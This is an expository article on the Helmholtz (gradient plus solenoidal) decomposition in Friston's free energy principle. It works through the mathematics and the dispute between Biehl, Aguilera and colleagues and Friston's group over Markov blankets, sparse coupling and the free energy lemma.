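# The Helmholtz decomposition in Friston's free energy principle and disputes over its generality

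## How noisy motion splits into a gradient part and a circulating part

The free energy principle is a theory of self-organisation that the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, first as an account of the brain and later as an account of anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. Its central claim, as Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) state it in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, is that any "thing" that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state can be construed as performing an elementary sort of Bayesian inference, which means revising beliefs about hidden causes in the light of evidence. Early versions of the argument were heuristic. According to Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, the formal version dates from 2012 and 2013. It starts from a generic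 equation for noisy motion and rewrites it until the inside of the system appears to move as an inference procedure would. The first step splits the motion into a part that climbs towards probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. All the later steps use those two parts, so the claim about inference depends on any condition that the split requires.

### The equation of motion and the four groups of states

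Let x stand for all the variables that describe a system together with its environment. They change according to

dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

The flow f gives the average velocity at each point. The term ω is Gaussian white noise with zero mean, no memory from one instant to the next, and covariance 2Γ, where Γ is the diffusion matrix. In his monograph *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) defends the assumption of no memory by supposing that the fluctuations change much faster than the states.

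A single path of this equation never settles down, but the distribution of many copies may. The steady-state density p(x) is that distribution once it has stopped changing, although every copy keeps moving. Some equations have no steady state. With f = 0, for example, the copies spread out for ever. As Millidge and colleagues explain, the theory takes the existence of a steady state as an axiom and derives consequences from it. The surprisal of a state is ℑ(x) = −ln p(x), which is high where the system rarely goes.

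Friston then sorts the variables into four groups. External states η belong to the environment and internal states μ to the system, and between them lie sensory states s and active states a. For a bacterium, Friston and colleagues put the cell membrane among the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it among the active ones. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket if, once they are known, internal and external states carry no further information about each other:

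p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a).

This is a condition on the steady-state density. It does not directly restrict which variables push on which.

One more quantity is needed to talk about inference. Suppose each internal state μ stands for a belief q(η; μ), a probability distribution over external states. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, write the variational free energy as

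F(s, a, μ) = ℑ(s, a, μ) + KL( q(η; μ) ‖ p(η | s, a) ).

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the true conditional distribution. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. So F is at least as large as the surprisal of the system's own states, and equals it when the belief is exact. The split supplies the premise that the motion runs downhill on surprisal, and it may then be possible to redescribe that motion as running downhill on F.

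### The split, and why circulation leaves the density alone

In its simplest form the split reads

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ,

where Q is an antisymmetric matrix, meaning that Qᵢⱼ = −Qⱼᵢ. The gradient part −Γ∇ℑ points towards more probable states. The circulating or solenoidal part is Q∇ℑ. (Authors differ over the sign of Q, which affects only the bookkeeping.) Friston calls this the key result on which most of the monograph rests.

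To see that the formula is consistent with a steady state, follow the probability. The Fokker–Planck equation, which governs how the cloud of copies evolves, sets the rate of change of p equal to −∇·J. Here J is the probability current, and for constant Γ it is

J = fp − Γ∇p.

The probability current is J = pf − Γ∇p, where the first term carries probability along with the flow f and the second is diffusion out of regions of high density. Because p = exp(−ℑ), the slope of the density is ∇p = −p∇ℑ, so the diffusion term equals +pΓ∇ℑ. The gradient part of the flow contributes −pΓ∇ℑ. These two contributions cancel at every point, leaving J = pQ∇ℑ.

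This leftover current must have zero divergence, so that probability neither builds up nor drains away anywhere. Since p∇ℑ = −∇p, the divergence for constant Q is −Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼp. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of Qᵢⱼ but leaves the second derivative unchanged, so the terms cancel in pairs and the sum is zero. Because Q is antisymmetric, Q∇ℑ is also perpendicular to ∇ℑ, so the circulating part runs along contours of equal probability.

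### A two-variable example

In a two-variable example, the flow is linear, f = Mx, where M has rows (−1, −2) and (2, −1), and Γ is the identity matrix. The steady state is the standard normal distribution. Its surprisal ℑ is half the squared distance from the origin plus a constant, so ∇ℑ = x. The split then requires M = Q − Γ, so Q has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0).

At the point (1, 0) the flow is (−1, 2). Its gradient part is (−1, 0), which points straight towards the peak. Its circulating part is (0, 2), which is at right angles to the gradient part and runs anticlockwise around the hill. Without noise, the system would spiral inwards, making a full turn every π units of time. Each turn would shrink its distance from the origin to about 4 per cent of its previous value, but noise keeps pushing the system back out.

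If the 2s are replaced by 0, the flow becomes −x and the circulation disappears, but the steady-state density is still the same standard normal. Any other number also leaves the density unchanged, and a negative one makes the rotation clockwise. So even a complete record of how often the system visits each state would not determine the speed or direction of rotation. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2012) use this fact to argue against optimal control theory, which specifies behaviour through a function giving the value of each state. They identify value with negative surprisal and point out that such a function cannot specify a policy with circulation unless Q is also given.

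When the example has no circulation, the current J is zero everywhere and each small movement is as frequent as its reverse. This condition is called detailed balance, and a film of the system looks statistically the same run backwards. With circulation, the reversed film shows clockwise rotation instead of anticlockwise. The density is steady but a current still flows, which is what "nonequilibrium steady state" means in this literature. *Structure of Stochastic Dynamics near Fixed Points* (2005), by Kwon, Ao and Thouless, gives the example of a light bulb running off a battery.

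When velocities or momenta are among the variables, a circulating part does not necessarily make a system nonequilibrium. A particle in a potential well, subject to friction and thermal noise, has a circulating part because its position and momentum each change the other, but its steady state is the ordinary thermal one. *The entropy production of stationary diffusions* (2022) shows that reversing time in this case gives back the same process if the sign of the momentum is also flipped. A nonzero Q therefore does not by itself show that something is driving the system from outside.

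### How general the split is

The derivation above used constant matrices. Dropping that assumption costs one extra term. For white noise and a smooth steady-state density that is positive everywhere, the general form is

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ − Λ, with Λᵢ = Σⱼ ∂ⱼ(Q − Γ)ᵢⱼ,

where Q and Γ may both depend on x. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), a contribution to a later round of the debate, writes the split in this form, and *The entropy production of stationary diffusions* contains a proof under mild regularity conditions. The idea is short. If p is steady, the current J has zero divergence. In three dimensions a field without divergence is the curl of some other field, and in any number of dimensions the corresponding statement is that J = −∇·(Qp) for some antisymmetric Q. Dividing by p and expanding the derivative yields Q∇ℑ together with Q's share of the correction. Varying Γ supplies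 the rest.

The flow of essentially any smooth diffusion with a smooth, positive steady state can be split into a gradient part and a circulating part. Beyond the assumption of a steady state, the split adds only a convenient way of writing the flow.

A constant Q is not always enough, even when the noise and the steady-state density are simple. One example is the flow f = (−x + y² − 1, −y − xy), again with Γ equal to the identity. The steady state is again the standard normal, as substituting it into the Fokker–Planck equation confirms. Here Q has rows (0, y) and (−y, 0). The product (Q − Γ)∇ℑ is (−x + y², −y − xy), and subtracting the correction Λ = (1, 0) gives the remaining −1 along the first axis. Without this correction, the standard normal would no longer be a steady state. No constant Q works, because a constant matrix times ∇ℑ = (x, y) is linear and this flow is not.

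Counting free functions also shows that, with Γ given and Q constant, the formula cannot represent most flows in two or more variables. A flow in n variables consists of n arbitrary functions, while the formula leaves only one free function, ℑ, and n(n − 1)/2 free numbers.

#### The relation to the textbook theorem

The split is named after Hermann von Helmholtz, and Friston, writing alone and with colleagues, equates it with the "fundamental theorem of vector calculus". That theorem divides a vector field into a part without curl and a part without divergence, and does not involve noise or probability. The two decompositions coincide when Γ is a constant multiple of the identity and Q is constant. Otherwise they can differ. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, −Γ∇ℑ generally has curl, as Friston and Ao acknowledge in a parenthesis. If Q varies, the circulating velocity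 can have divergence, and only the current, velocity times density, is guaranteed to have none. In the nonlinear example just given, the circulating velocity is (y² − 1, −xy), whose divergence is −x.

Unequal noise also means that the circulating part Q∇ℑ, though always perpendicular to ∇ℑ, need not be perpendicular to the gradient part Γ∇ℑ. *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* (2012) derives the perpendicular decomposition for a diffusion matrix equal to the identity.

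*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives a better, geometric reason for the name. One component of the flow runs along the contours of the density and the other runs across them. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) treats the name as an analogy and notes that other authors arrived at the same decomposition under the names "landscape and flux framework", "SDE decomposition" and "GENERIC".

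#### Q is not unique

Together, f, Γ and p determine both parts of the motion. The gradient part follows from Γ and p, and the circulating part is the remainder. The matrix Q, however, is not unique. In three dimensions, let K be the matrix that forms the cross product of any vector with ∇ℑ. K gives zero when applied to ∇ℑ and contributes nothing to Λ, so adding any constant multiple of K to Q leaves the flow unchanged. Even in a linear system, a constant Q and a whole family of Qs that vary with the state describe the same motion.

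For linear systems there is an obvious choice. If f = Mx and Γ is constant, a constant Q must satisfy

MQ + QMᵀ = ΓMᵀ − MΓ,

which Kwon and colleagues show to have exactly one solution whenever the system is stable. (The matrices of the rotation example satisfy it.) Nonlinear systems offer no such default. This matters later on, because Friston's argument sets certain blocks of Q to zero, and for a nonlinear system such a condition is ambiguous until one says which Q is meant.

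### Where the split came from

The ideas behind the decomposition predate the free energy principle. *The entropy production of stationary diffusions* traces the steady probability current to Edward Nelson in 1967 and credits Robert Graham with recognizing in 1977 that the split matters for nonequilibrium thermodynamics. Friston took the decomposition from the physicist Ping Ao, so Millidge and colleagues call it the Ao decomposition.

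Ao's aim was to find a potential, something like an energy landscape, for systems without detailed balance, such as networks of genes. Ao (2008), in *Stochastic Dynamical Structure (SDS) of Nonequilibrium Processes*, whose main results first appeared in 2004, rewrites the noisy equation as

(S + A) dx/dt = −∇φ + ξ.

S is a symmetric friction matrix, A is an antisymmetric matrix whose force does no work, φ is the potential, and ξ is noise. Ao relates the noise to the friction by setting its covariance to 2S. Inverting S + A gives Γ plus an antisymmetric matrix, −Q in the notation above, so the flow becomes f = (Q − Γ)∇φ. This form has no correction term, even when Q varies.

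It is missing because Ao reads the noisy equation differently. To find the steady state, Ao gives the system a small mass, solves the enlarged problem, and lets the mass go to zero. The resulting density is proportional to exp(−φ). In the standard reading, due to Kiyosi Itô, the same f and Γ can have a different steady state. In the nonlinear example, applying Ao's procedure to the flow (−x + y², −y − xy) gives the standard normal, because taking the mass to zero in effect adds the push of −1 along the first axis. In Itô's reading, that push has to be written into f. *Relation of a New Interpretation of Stochastic Differential Equations to Ito Process* (2011), which Ao co-wrote, acknowledges that the construction "does not explicitly specify a classical integration method". *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor* (2015) says that the two steady states are commonly confused in the literature.

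Ao also claimed that the construction is unique, arguing that it imposes n² conditions on n² unknowns, but uniqueness fails for more than two variables. *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor* contains a theorem that, away from points where ∇φ vanishes, the matrices keep (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is none for two variables, one for three and three for four. In 2005, Kwon, Ao and Thouless had established the split for linear systems and warned that the simple formula might not give a steady state if Q varied in space.

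The split entered Friston's programme through his 2012 paper with Ao, in which they let Q depend on the state but also set Q∇ℑ equal to a curl, which makes it divergence-free. This holds automatically when Q is constant, but is an additional assumption when Q varies, and the nonlinear example violates it. By 2019 Friston had made the assumption explicit in a footnote, taking Q to be constant, "at least locally", and Γ to be a multiple of the identity.

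### The dispute over constant matrices and white noise

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) begin *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, the most detailed early criticism of the theory, with this point. They observe that the four papers they examine, including Friston's 2019 monograph, treat both matrices as constant. They write that the matrices can vary in nonlinear models, and that the equation that fixes Q then holds only approximately. They add that the published derivations assume Gaussian noise without memory. Friston and colleagues reply in a footnote that, contrary to what Biehl and colleagues assert, the decomposition "is not limited to linear systems".

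Part of the disagreement arises because the reply, from 2020, answers an earlier draft. The journal's published referee reports on *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* quote a draft as saying that, for general nonlinear models, the formula for the flow "must be modified". The referee objected that the formula still holds and only the equation for Q needs changing. In the 2021 version, the reservation applies to the equation for Q.

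The remaining claims of the two positions are compatible. The split extends to nonlinear systems, sometimes even with constant matrices. For example, a density proportional to exp(−x⁴ − y⁴), combined with the Q of the rotation example, gives a cubic flow and needs no correction. Da Costa and colleagues, a group that includes Friston, give the general version with varying matrices and the extra term. But extending the split to *all* smooth diffusions with a smooth, positive steady state depends on letting Q vary, which the papers that Biehl and colleagues criticise do not do. The 2012 paper with Ao did let Q vary, but also assumed that Q∇ℑ has no divergence. The referee's remark that the formula needs no change can be relied on only in Ao's reading of the noise, because in Itô's reading the formula needs Λ.

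The constancy of Q and Γ also matters for the next step. Friston and colleagues differentiate the split to obtain J = (Q − Γ)H, where J now stands for the matrix of direct influences between variables (the Jacobian of f) and H for the matrix of second derivatives of surprisal, which records conditional independence. They use this equation to get from direct influences to conditional independence. If Q or Γ varies, the equation gains further terms, as *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* sets out, and a zero in one matrix implies much less about zeros in the other.

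The critics' point about noise needs less qualification. The general theorem covers diffusions, which are driven by white noise whose strength may vary from place to place. One referee thought that the framework "should be valid for non-Markovian situations" and had heard from mathematicians of a rigorous proof for linear dynamics, but the referee's report gives no reference. A common way to handle noise with memory is to add variables until white noise drives the enlarged system, and Da Costa and colleagues do something similar for sensory states. The split then applies to the enlarged system, and each extra variable must be assigned to one of the four groups.

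None of this affects Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples, because they use linear systems with white noise, for which constant matrices always exist and the simple formula is exact.

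## Friston's step from flow to inference, and Biehl's counterexamples

The dispute over linear systems concerns the argument Friston builds on the Helmholtz decomposition. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that any system with a steady state and a Markov blanket will appear to infer what lies outside it. He calls the proof heuristic, but concludes that lifelike self-organisation is almost inevitable where forces have a short range. Distant parts then cannot affect each other directly, so whatever lies between them forms a blanket. On his account, a candle flame cannot have a blanket because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

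### The argument of 2013

The argument starts from sparse coupling. External states do not push directly on active or internal states, and internal states do not push directly on external or sensory ones. The flow therefore has the form

f_η(η, s, a), f_s(η, s, a), f_a(s, a, μ), f_μ(s, a, μ).

Friston treats these equations as a formal statement of the Markov blanket, so the proof never separates the two conditions.

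Applying the split, f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ, then produces an apparent paradox. The flow of the internal states does not depend on the external states, yet it climbs a density that does. (The circulating part makes the climb roundabout, "like walking up a winding mountain path".) Friston resolves the paradox by averaging. Since f_μ is the same for every value of η, it equals its own average over η with the other states fixed. The average replaces the surprisal of all four groups with the surprisal of s, a and μ alone, and the slope in the η direction averages to zero. For constant matrices the full result is

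f_μ = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)∇_μ ℑ(s, a, μ) + Q_μa ∇_a ℑ(s, a, μ) + Q_μs ∇_s ℑ(s, a, μ),

with a matching formula for the active states. The 2013 proof keeps only the first term, so that internal and active states each follow only their own gradients.

Next comes the free energy lemma. It asserts that some belief q(η; μ), which depends on the internal states alone, satisfies

f_μ = (Q_μμ − Γ_μμ)∇_μ F and f_a = (Q_aa − Γ_aa)∇_a F.

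The divergence in F measures how far the belief is from the posterior, the true conditional distribution of η, which is p(η | s, a) when there is a blanket. The flow already descends the surprisal, so it can also descend F only if the divergence adds nothing to the gradient. Friston concludes that the gradients of the divergence vanish, so the divergence is at its minimum and the belief must equal the posterior. On this basis, he writes that the internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

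### What the 2019 versions changed

In the 2019 monograph, Friston works out the average for any group of states and keeps the term Q_μa but not Q_μs. In an appendix, he also tries to derive the blanket from sparse coupling.

The larger change is in which internal state encodes the belief. In 2013 it was the actual state at each moment. In the monograph and the shorter *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* (Parr, Da Costa and Friston, 2019), it is the most likely state given the blanket state b = (s, a), written μ(b). For example, if b is a pattern of activity on the retina together with an eye position, μ(b) is the most probable activity in the visual cortex and η(b) is the most probable location of the object.

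Parr and colleagues assume that a function σ maps μ(b) to η(b). Each μ(b) then labels a belief, which they take to be a Gaussian centred on σ(μ(b)). They use the chain rule to convert the motion of η(b) into motion of μ(b), which gives a descent on F. For simplicity, they also assume that Q is block-diagonal, meaning there is no solenoidal coupling between different groups.

### Sparse coupling without a blanket

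Biehl and colleagues test the argument on linear systems with one variable in each group and Γ equal to the identity. In these systems, the matrix J of direct influences is constant, and the curvature H of surprisal is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The blanket exists exactly when H_ημ = 0.

In their first example every state decays at rate 1 and every influence that sparse coupling permits has strength −2/3. The entry H_ημ comes out as −12/85. Internal and external states still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket, so the blanket fails. The relation J = (Q − Γ)H shows how this can happen. With Q_ηs = 1/8 and Q_ηa = −3/8, the direct influence of μ on η is

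J_ημ = −H_ημ + Q_ηs H_sμ + Q_ηa H_aμ = 96/680 + 31/680 − 127/680 = 0.

The direct influence is zero because three nonzero terms cancel. Friston overlooks this possibility in the appendix to his monograph. He sets the same kind of sum to zero and infers that H_ημ must be zero because Γ is positive definite.

The converse also fails, because a system can have a Markov blanket without sparse coupling. For example, H_ημ is zero when the permitted influences have strength −1/2 and the four forbidden ones have strength about −0.08.

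These examples count against the 2013 paper and the monograph, which both infer one condition from the other. They do not apply to Parr and colleagues' block-diagonal Q, which has no cross terms to produce the cancellation.

### The missing circulating terms

A system with both sparse coupling and a blanket can still have cross terms in Q. Biehl and colleagues construct one in which every off-diagonal entry of Q is nonzero, including the entry that links internal and external states. In the internal state's equation of motion, the sensory state's coefficient is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354. The internal state's own gradient contributes only 0.182 of this, and nearly all the rest comes through Q_μs, which the 2013 formula omits. The monograph's extra term, Q_μa, changes the coefficient by less than 0.001, so the monograph's formula fails here too.

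Assuming a block-diagonal Q would make the 2013 formula correct, but at a price. Each block of J is then J_ij = (Q_ii − Γ_ii)H_ij. The matrix in brackets is invertible, so J_ij is zero exactly when H_ij is zero. Because H is symmetric, a missing influence in one direction means a missing influence in the other. Sparse coupling forbids internal states from acting on sensory ones, so sensory states cannot act directly on internal ones either. In the same way, active states lose their direct effect on the environment. What remains is a chain,

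η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ,

in which sensory input reaches the inside only by way of the active states. This is an awkward result for Parr and colleagues, who introduce sensory and active states as the channels between inside and outside. Biehl and colleagues treat it as a problem of interpretation, because the mathematics is consistent.

### Why the 2013 lemma fails

A system small enough to work out by hand refutes the lemma. The active state drives the external state, and nothing else interacts:

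dη/dt = −η + a/2 + ω_η, ds/dt = −s + ω_s, da/dt = −a + ω_a, dμ/dt = −μ + ω_μ.

The system has sparse coupling and a Markov blanket, and its active and internal states follow only their own gradients, so it meets all the lemma's assumptions. The external state lags behind the active one, and the best estimate of η is a/4, with variance 17/16.

Let m(μ) be the mean of the belief. Apart from terms that do not involve a, the divergence is (8/17)(m(μ) − a/4)². Its derivative with respect to a is −(4/17)(m(μ) − a/4), which the lemma requires to be zero for every a and every μ. But μ varies independently of a, so m(μ) cannot always equal a/4, and no belief that depends only on the internal state meets this requirement.

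The 2013 lemma is stated for every system with a blanket, so this example counts against it even if the internal state is idle and nobody would expect it to infer anything. Biehl and colleagues also derive a general requirement that H_ηa be zero in linear systems whose active and internal states follow only their own gradients. Active states must then carry no information about the environment beyond what the other states carry, which rules out any action whose effects the senses have not fully registered.

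The lemma still fails when the omitted terms of Q are restored. In the system where every entry of Q is nonzero, the estimate of η must fall as μ rises to satisfy the equation for the active state, but must rise with μ to satisfy the equation for the internal state.

#### A flat divergence can still be large

The last step of the 2013 proof goes from vanishing gradients to equality of belief and posterior. To test it, Biehl and colleagues use a chain in which every state decays at rate 1 and pushes on its neighbours with strength 1/2. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean s/2 and variance 1. Let the belief be a Gaussian with fixed mean m and variance 1. The divergence is then

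½(m − s/2)².

Neither a nor μ appears in this expression, so both gradients vanish everywhere and the lemma holds for any m. The average divergence is 0.3 for a belief centred on 0 and 50.3 for a belief centred on 10, yet both beliefs satisfy the lemma. Because the expression is flat in a and μ, it has no minimum for those states to reach.

In this chain, the lemma holds only for beliefs whose mean m(μ) does not depend on the internal state μ. If the mean changed with μ, the slope of the divergence in the μ direction would contain the term −m′(μ)s/2, which no other term can cancel for all s.

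Biehl and colleagues extend both counterexamples to a later form of the proof that includes velocities, accelerations and higher derivatives among the states. They do so by building infinitely many independent copies of the original system.

### The reply on coupling and blankets

Friston and colleagues write that all the observations are interesting, some are correct, and "none confound the FEP". They concede that neither sparse coupling nor a blanket implies the other, and they restrict the principle to blankets that arise under sparse coupling. They acknowledge that early formulations did not state this restriction and call much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". The restriction excludes the example with a blanket but no sparse coupling, which they describe as fine-tuning.

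They also give up the block-diagonal Q as a general requirement, though they think the chain may be common where coupling has a short range. The weaker condition forbids solenoidal coupling only between the autonomous states (a, μ) and the non-autonomous states (η, s):

Q_ηa = Q_ημ = Q_sa = Q_sμ = 0.

Circulation is still possible between external and sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air. It is also possible between internal and active states, and they cite the neural circuits that generate the rhythm of breathing as an example.

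The blanket and this condition on Q are not quite enough to give sparse coupling. Friston and colleagues add two further conditional independences, H_ηa = 0 and H_sμ = 0. Once the other states are given, active states carry no information about external ones, and sensory states carry none about internal ones. Multiplying out J = (Q − Γ)H then gives

J_μs = −Q_aμᵀ H_as and J_sμ = 0.

Sensory states can now act on internal states without any direct influence in return, provided that Q_aμ and H_as are both nonzero.

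The chain with strengths of 1/2 illustrates the effect. Its internal state obeys dμ/dt = −μ + a/2 + ω_μ. Setting Q_aμ = 1 leaves the steady-state density as it was, but changes the equation to

dμ/dt = −μ/2 − a/2 + s/2 + ω_μ.

The sensory state now directly influences the internal state. This answers the objection that removing solenoidal terms must cut the internal state off from the sensory state.

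The argument relies heavily on the two added independences, however, and neither sparse coupling nor a blanket implies them. Biehl and colleagues' system with a full Q has both sparse coupling and a blanket, so it satisfies the restriction as Friston and colleagues state it in words. It falls outside their equations because its sensory and active states are the pair with a zero entry in H. Friston and colleagues describe it as a counterexample to their functional form and not to the assumptions of the lemma. This description is fair only if the functional form is among those assumptions, in which case the principle covers fewer systems than "blankets that arise under sparse coupling" suggests.

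The preprint by Friston and colleagues called these constraints "the most general or canonical". A referee asked what they were more general than, and the published version drops the phrase. In the published reviews, the same referee observed that the paper gave sufficient conditions for a blanket, but neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for the lemma.

### Whose belief is it?

Friston and colleagues answer the refutation of the lemma by appealing to the newer definition, which attaches the belief to the expected internal state given the blanket. They therefore discount derivations that attach it to the momentary internal state, though they grant that the 2013 paper failed to specify the expected state. Biehl and colleagues regard the newer version as a different proposal and say that their technical critique does not cover it. Little disagreement therefore remains about the 2013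 lemma.

Biehl and colleagues raise a problem of interpretation for the newer version. Because μ(b) is a function of the blanket (the sensory and active states), the blanket fixes the belief exactly, while the actual internal state gives only a noisy indication of it. By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, the internal state can never be more informative about the belief than the blanket is. And unless the internal states cluster tightly around μ(b), they are rarely near it. It is then unclear why one should attribute the belief to the internal states rather than to the blanket.

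Friston and colleagues accept that the inferential reading emerges only on average, and they compare this with the way neuroscientists average many recordings of the brain's response to a stimulus. Such averages can reveal a real relation between brain and stimulus, but they do not settle the question of encoding, because the brain may never be in the average state.

The extra independences in the reply create a further difficulty for the newer version, because they make the distribution of internal states given the blanket depend only on a, and that of external states only on s. In the chain with Q_aμ = 1, the expected internal state is a/2 and the expected external state is s/2. If a = 0, the expected internal state is 0 whether s is 0 or 2, but the expected external state is 0 when s = 0 and 1 when s = 2. So the function σ that Parr and colleagues rely on does not exist here, even though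 the sensory state directly influences the internal one. They note that σ is well defined if different blanket states always give different most likely internal states, and this system violates that condition.

The function can exist, at least approximately, if the active states track the sensory states closely. Friston and colleagues' example of a mercury thermometer meets this condition. The ambient temperature is the external state, the bulb's temperature is the sensory state, the mercury's volume is the active state, and the column's height is the internal state. The height depends on the volume, which follows the bulb's temperature closely enough to stand in for it. They give no equations for the thermometer. One referee, an expert in nonequilibrium statistical mechanics, repeatedly asked for a simple worked model and opposed publication in all three rounds of review.

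### Exact and approximate inference

Friston and colleagues respond to the objection that the divergence can be arbitrarily large by arguing that its size does not matter, because adding a constant to F leaves its gradients, and so the motion, unchanged. They then distinguish two interpretations of the flow.

On the exact reading, one stipulates that the belief is the posterior, so the divergence is zero by definition, but nothing specifies how the internal states encode the belief. On the approximate reading, one chooses a form for the belief, such as a Gaussian, and lets the internal states set its mean and variance. The divergence is then generally not zero, and the motion follows the gradient of F only to the extent that the divergence changes slowly from state to state. Friston and colleagues say that nothing guarantees this. They therefore claim only that one can always read a system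 at steady state as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", not that it minimises variational free energy.

This defends the redescription of the motion better than it defends the word "inference". In the chain, a belief permanently centred on 10 passes the test because its divergence does not vary with the internal and active states, but the belief is badly wrong almost all the time. A belief whose mean follows the internal state can pass only approximately, and the reply sets no standard for how close the approximation must be. The exact reading does guarantee accuracy, but it needs a single posterior for each expected internal state, and the chain with Q_aμ = 1 does not have one.

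## How rare the required systems are, and what average flows reveal

Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples prove that steps in Friston's argument can fail, but a few purpose-built systems give little idea of how often. Friston wrote in 2013 that there are "probably an uncountable number of Markov blankets in the universe". In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined a whole family of linear systems to find out how many meet the theory's conditions, and how much an observer can then learn from the free energy gradient about what a system does.

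### Blankets under weak coupling

They write the matrix of direct influences as J = −I + C. Every variable decays at rate 1, and C holds the influences between variables, which are small. They take sparse coupling and a steady state for granted and expand everything else in powers of C. With unit noise,

H = I − ½(C + Cᵀ) + ¼(CᵀC − CCᵀ) + …

Q = ½(C − Cᵀ) + ¼(C² − (Cᵀ)²) + …

To first order, an off-diagonal entry of H is minus the average of two variables' influences on each other. The matching entry of Q is half the difference between those influences.

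A small case shows the sizes involved. Let each group contain one variable, and let every influence that sparse coupling permits have strength 0.1.

| Pair | Direct influence | Entry of H | Entry of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| η and s, s and a, a and μ | both ways | about −0.1 | close to 0 |
| η and a, s and μ | one way | about −0.05 | about 0.05 in size |
| η and μ | none | about −0.005 | close to 0 |

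A blanket requires H_ημ to be zero. Its first-order term vanishes because internal and external states do not act on each other. The second-order term is

H_ημ ≈ −¼(C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa) = −0.005,

and solving the system exactly gives −0.0052. Internal and external states therefore have a correlation of about 0.005 once the blanket is known. In Biehl and colleagues' first example, which has the same wiring but strengths of −2/3, the correlation is about 0.15. An exact blanket would need the terms to cancel, but weak coupling is enough for an approximate one.

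The blanket holds better in some wirings, such as the one-way ring η → s → μ → a → η, where the second-order term is zero. If the four influences in the ring are equal, the blanket is exact at any strength for which the system is stable, because C then commutes with its transpose and the expansion of H stops after the first-order term. If they are unequal, the blanket generally fails as they grow stronger.

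*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, one of several published replies, explains why the blanket fails. If Q is constant and μ has no direct influence on η, a blanket exists exactly when the products Q_ηi H_iμ, summed over every variable i other than η, equal zero. In the small case, the solenoidal coupling between external and active states prevents a blanket, because the active state contributes 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.005, which is nearly the whole sum.

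### Why the condition on Q is harder to meet

The coupling Q_ηa is ten times larger than the leak it causes. It is also always half as large as the influence of a on η, so weakening the couplings never makes Q_ηa negligible relative to that influence.

To first order, an entry of Q is zero only if the two variables influence each other equally. Under sparse coupling, removing every cross term therefore leaves Biehl and colleagues' chain, η ↔ s ↔ a ↔ μ, now with equal influence in both directions along every link.

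Friston's weaker condition on Q barely helps here, because it also sets Q_ηa and Q_sμ to zero. It does allow sensory states to influence internal states through the term −Q_aμ H_as. But with one variable per group and no coupling above 0.1, neither factor can be much larger than 0.1, so this influence is at most about 0.01.

Symmetric influence describes organisms poorly. In the symmetric chain, only circulation inside a group can keep the system out of equilibrium. With one variable per group there is no circulation, so a film of the organism and its environment would look statistically the same run backwards. A film of a cell taking in nutrients and expelling waste would look very different in reverse. Aguilera and colleagues argue that organisms need asymmetric exchanges to make their inside different from their outside and to regulate the flow of matter and energy.

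### Do large or nonlinear systems fare better?

The reply in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* accepts that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket, but objects that calling suitable systems "rare" assumes some distribution over systems. If interactions are local, most entries of Q and H are zero in a large system. Two vectors that are mostly zeros usually have no nonzero entries in the same position, so the sums that must be zero probably are. For nonlinear systems, the reply also requires that the solenoidal coupling between two variables depend only on those two.

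The argument works for a randomly chosen pair of variables, but a blanket requires the sum to vanish for *every* pair of an external and an internal variable, including pairs that touch the same active state. For those pairs, adding distant variables to the system does not change the product Q_ηa H_aμ. *On Bayesian mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) reports a later proof of an approximate version, which uses a "blanket index" to measure how far the sums are from zero. According to the paper, the probability that the index vanishes tends to one as the dimension grows. It concludes that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems. Whether this holds for a particular organism depends on whether its couplings resemble the random ones in the proof.

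Friston himself answered that linear systems describe life poorly, according to Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022). Conor Heins, who co-wrote the reply on sparse coupling, also co-wrote this follow-up. The researchers tested two nonlinear models by estimating the conditional mutual information between inside and outside, which is zero exactly when there is a blanket.

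One model couples two Lorenz systems, which are chaotic systems with three variables each. Each system drives the other through its first variable, and these two variables form the candidate blanket. The researchers estimated the density from 10 million trajectories, using a grid with 25 bins in each of six dimensions. The conditional mutual information was clearly positive for the coupled pair. The estimate must be rough because the grid has about 244 million cells, but an uncoupled pair on the same grid gave a value close to zero.

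Their other model is an Ising network of six spins, each +1 or −1, that update one at a time. It is small enough to calculate exactly. They drew 10,000 sets of couplings with a standard deviation of about 0.12 and a mean of either 1/6 or 0. For comparison, they also set every coupling to 1/6, which makes influence symmetric and puts the network at equilibrium. The equilibrium network had an exact blanket. In the others, the conditional mutual information rose with entropy production, a measure of distance from equilibrium, and the rise was most noticeable near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

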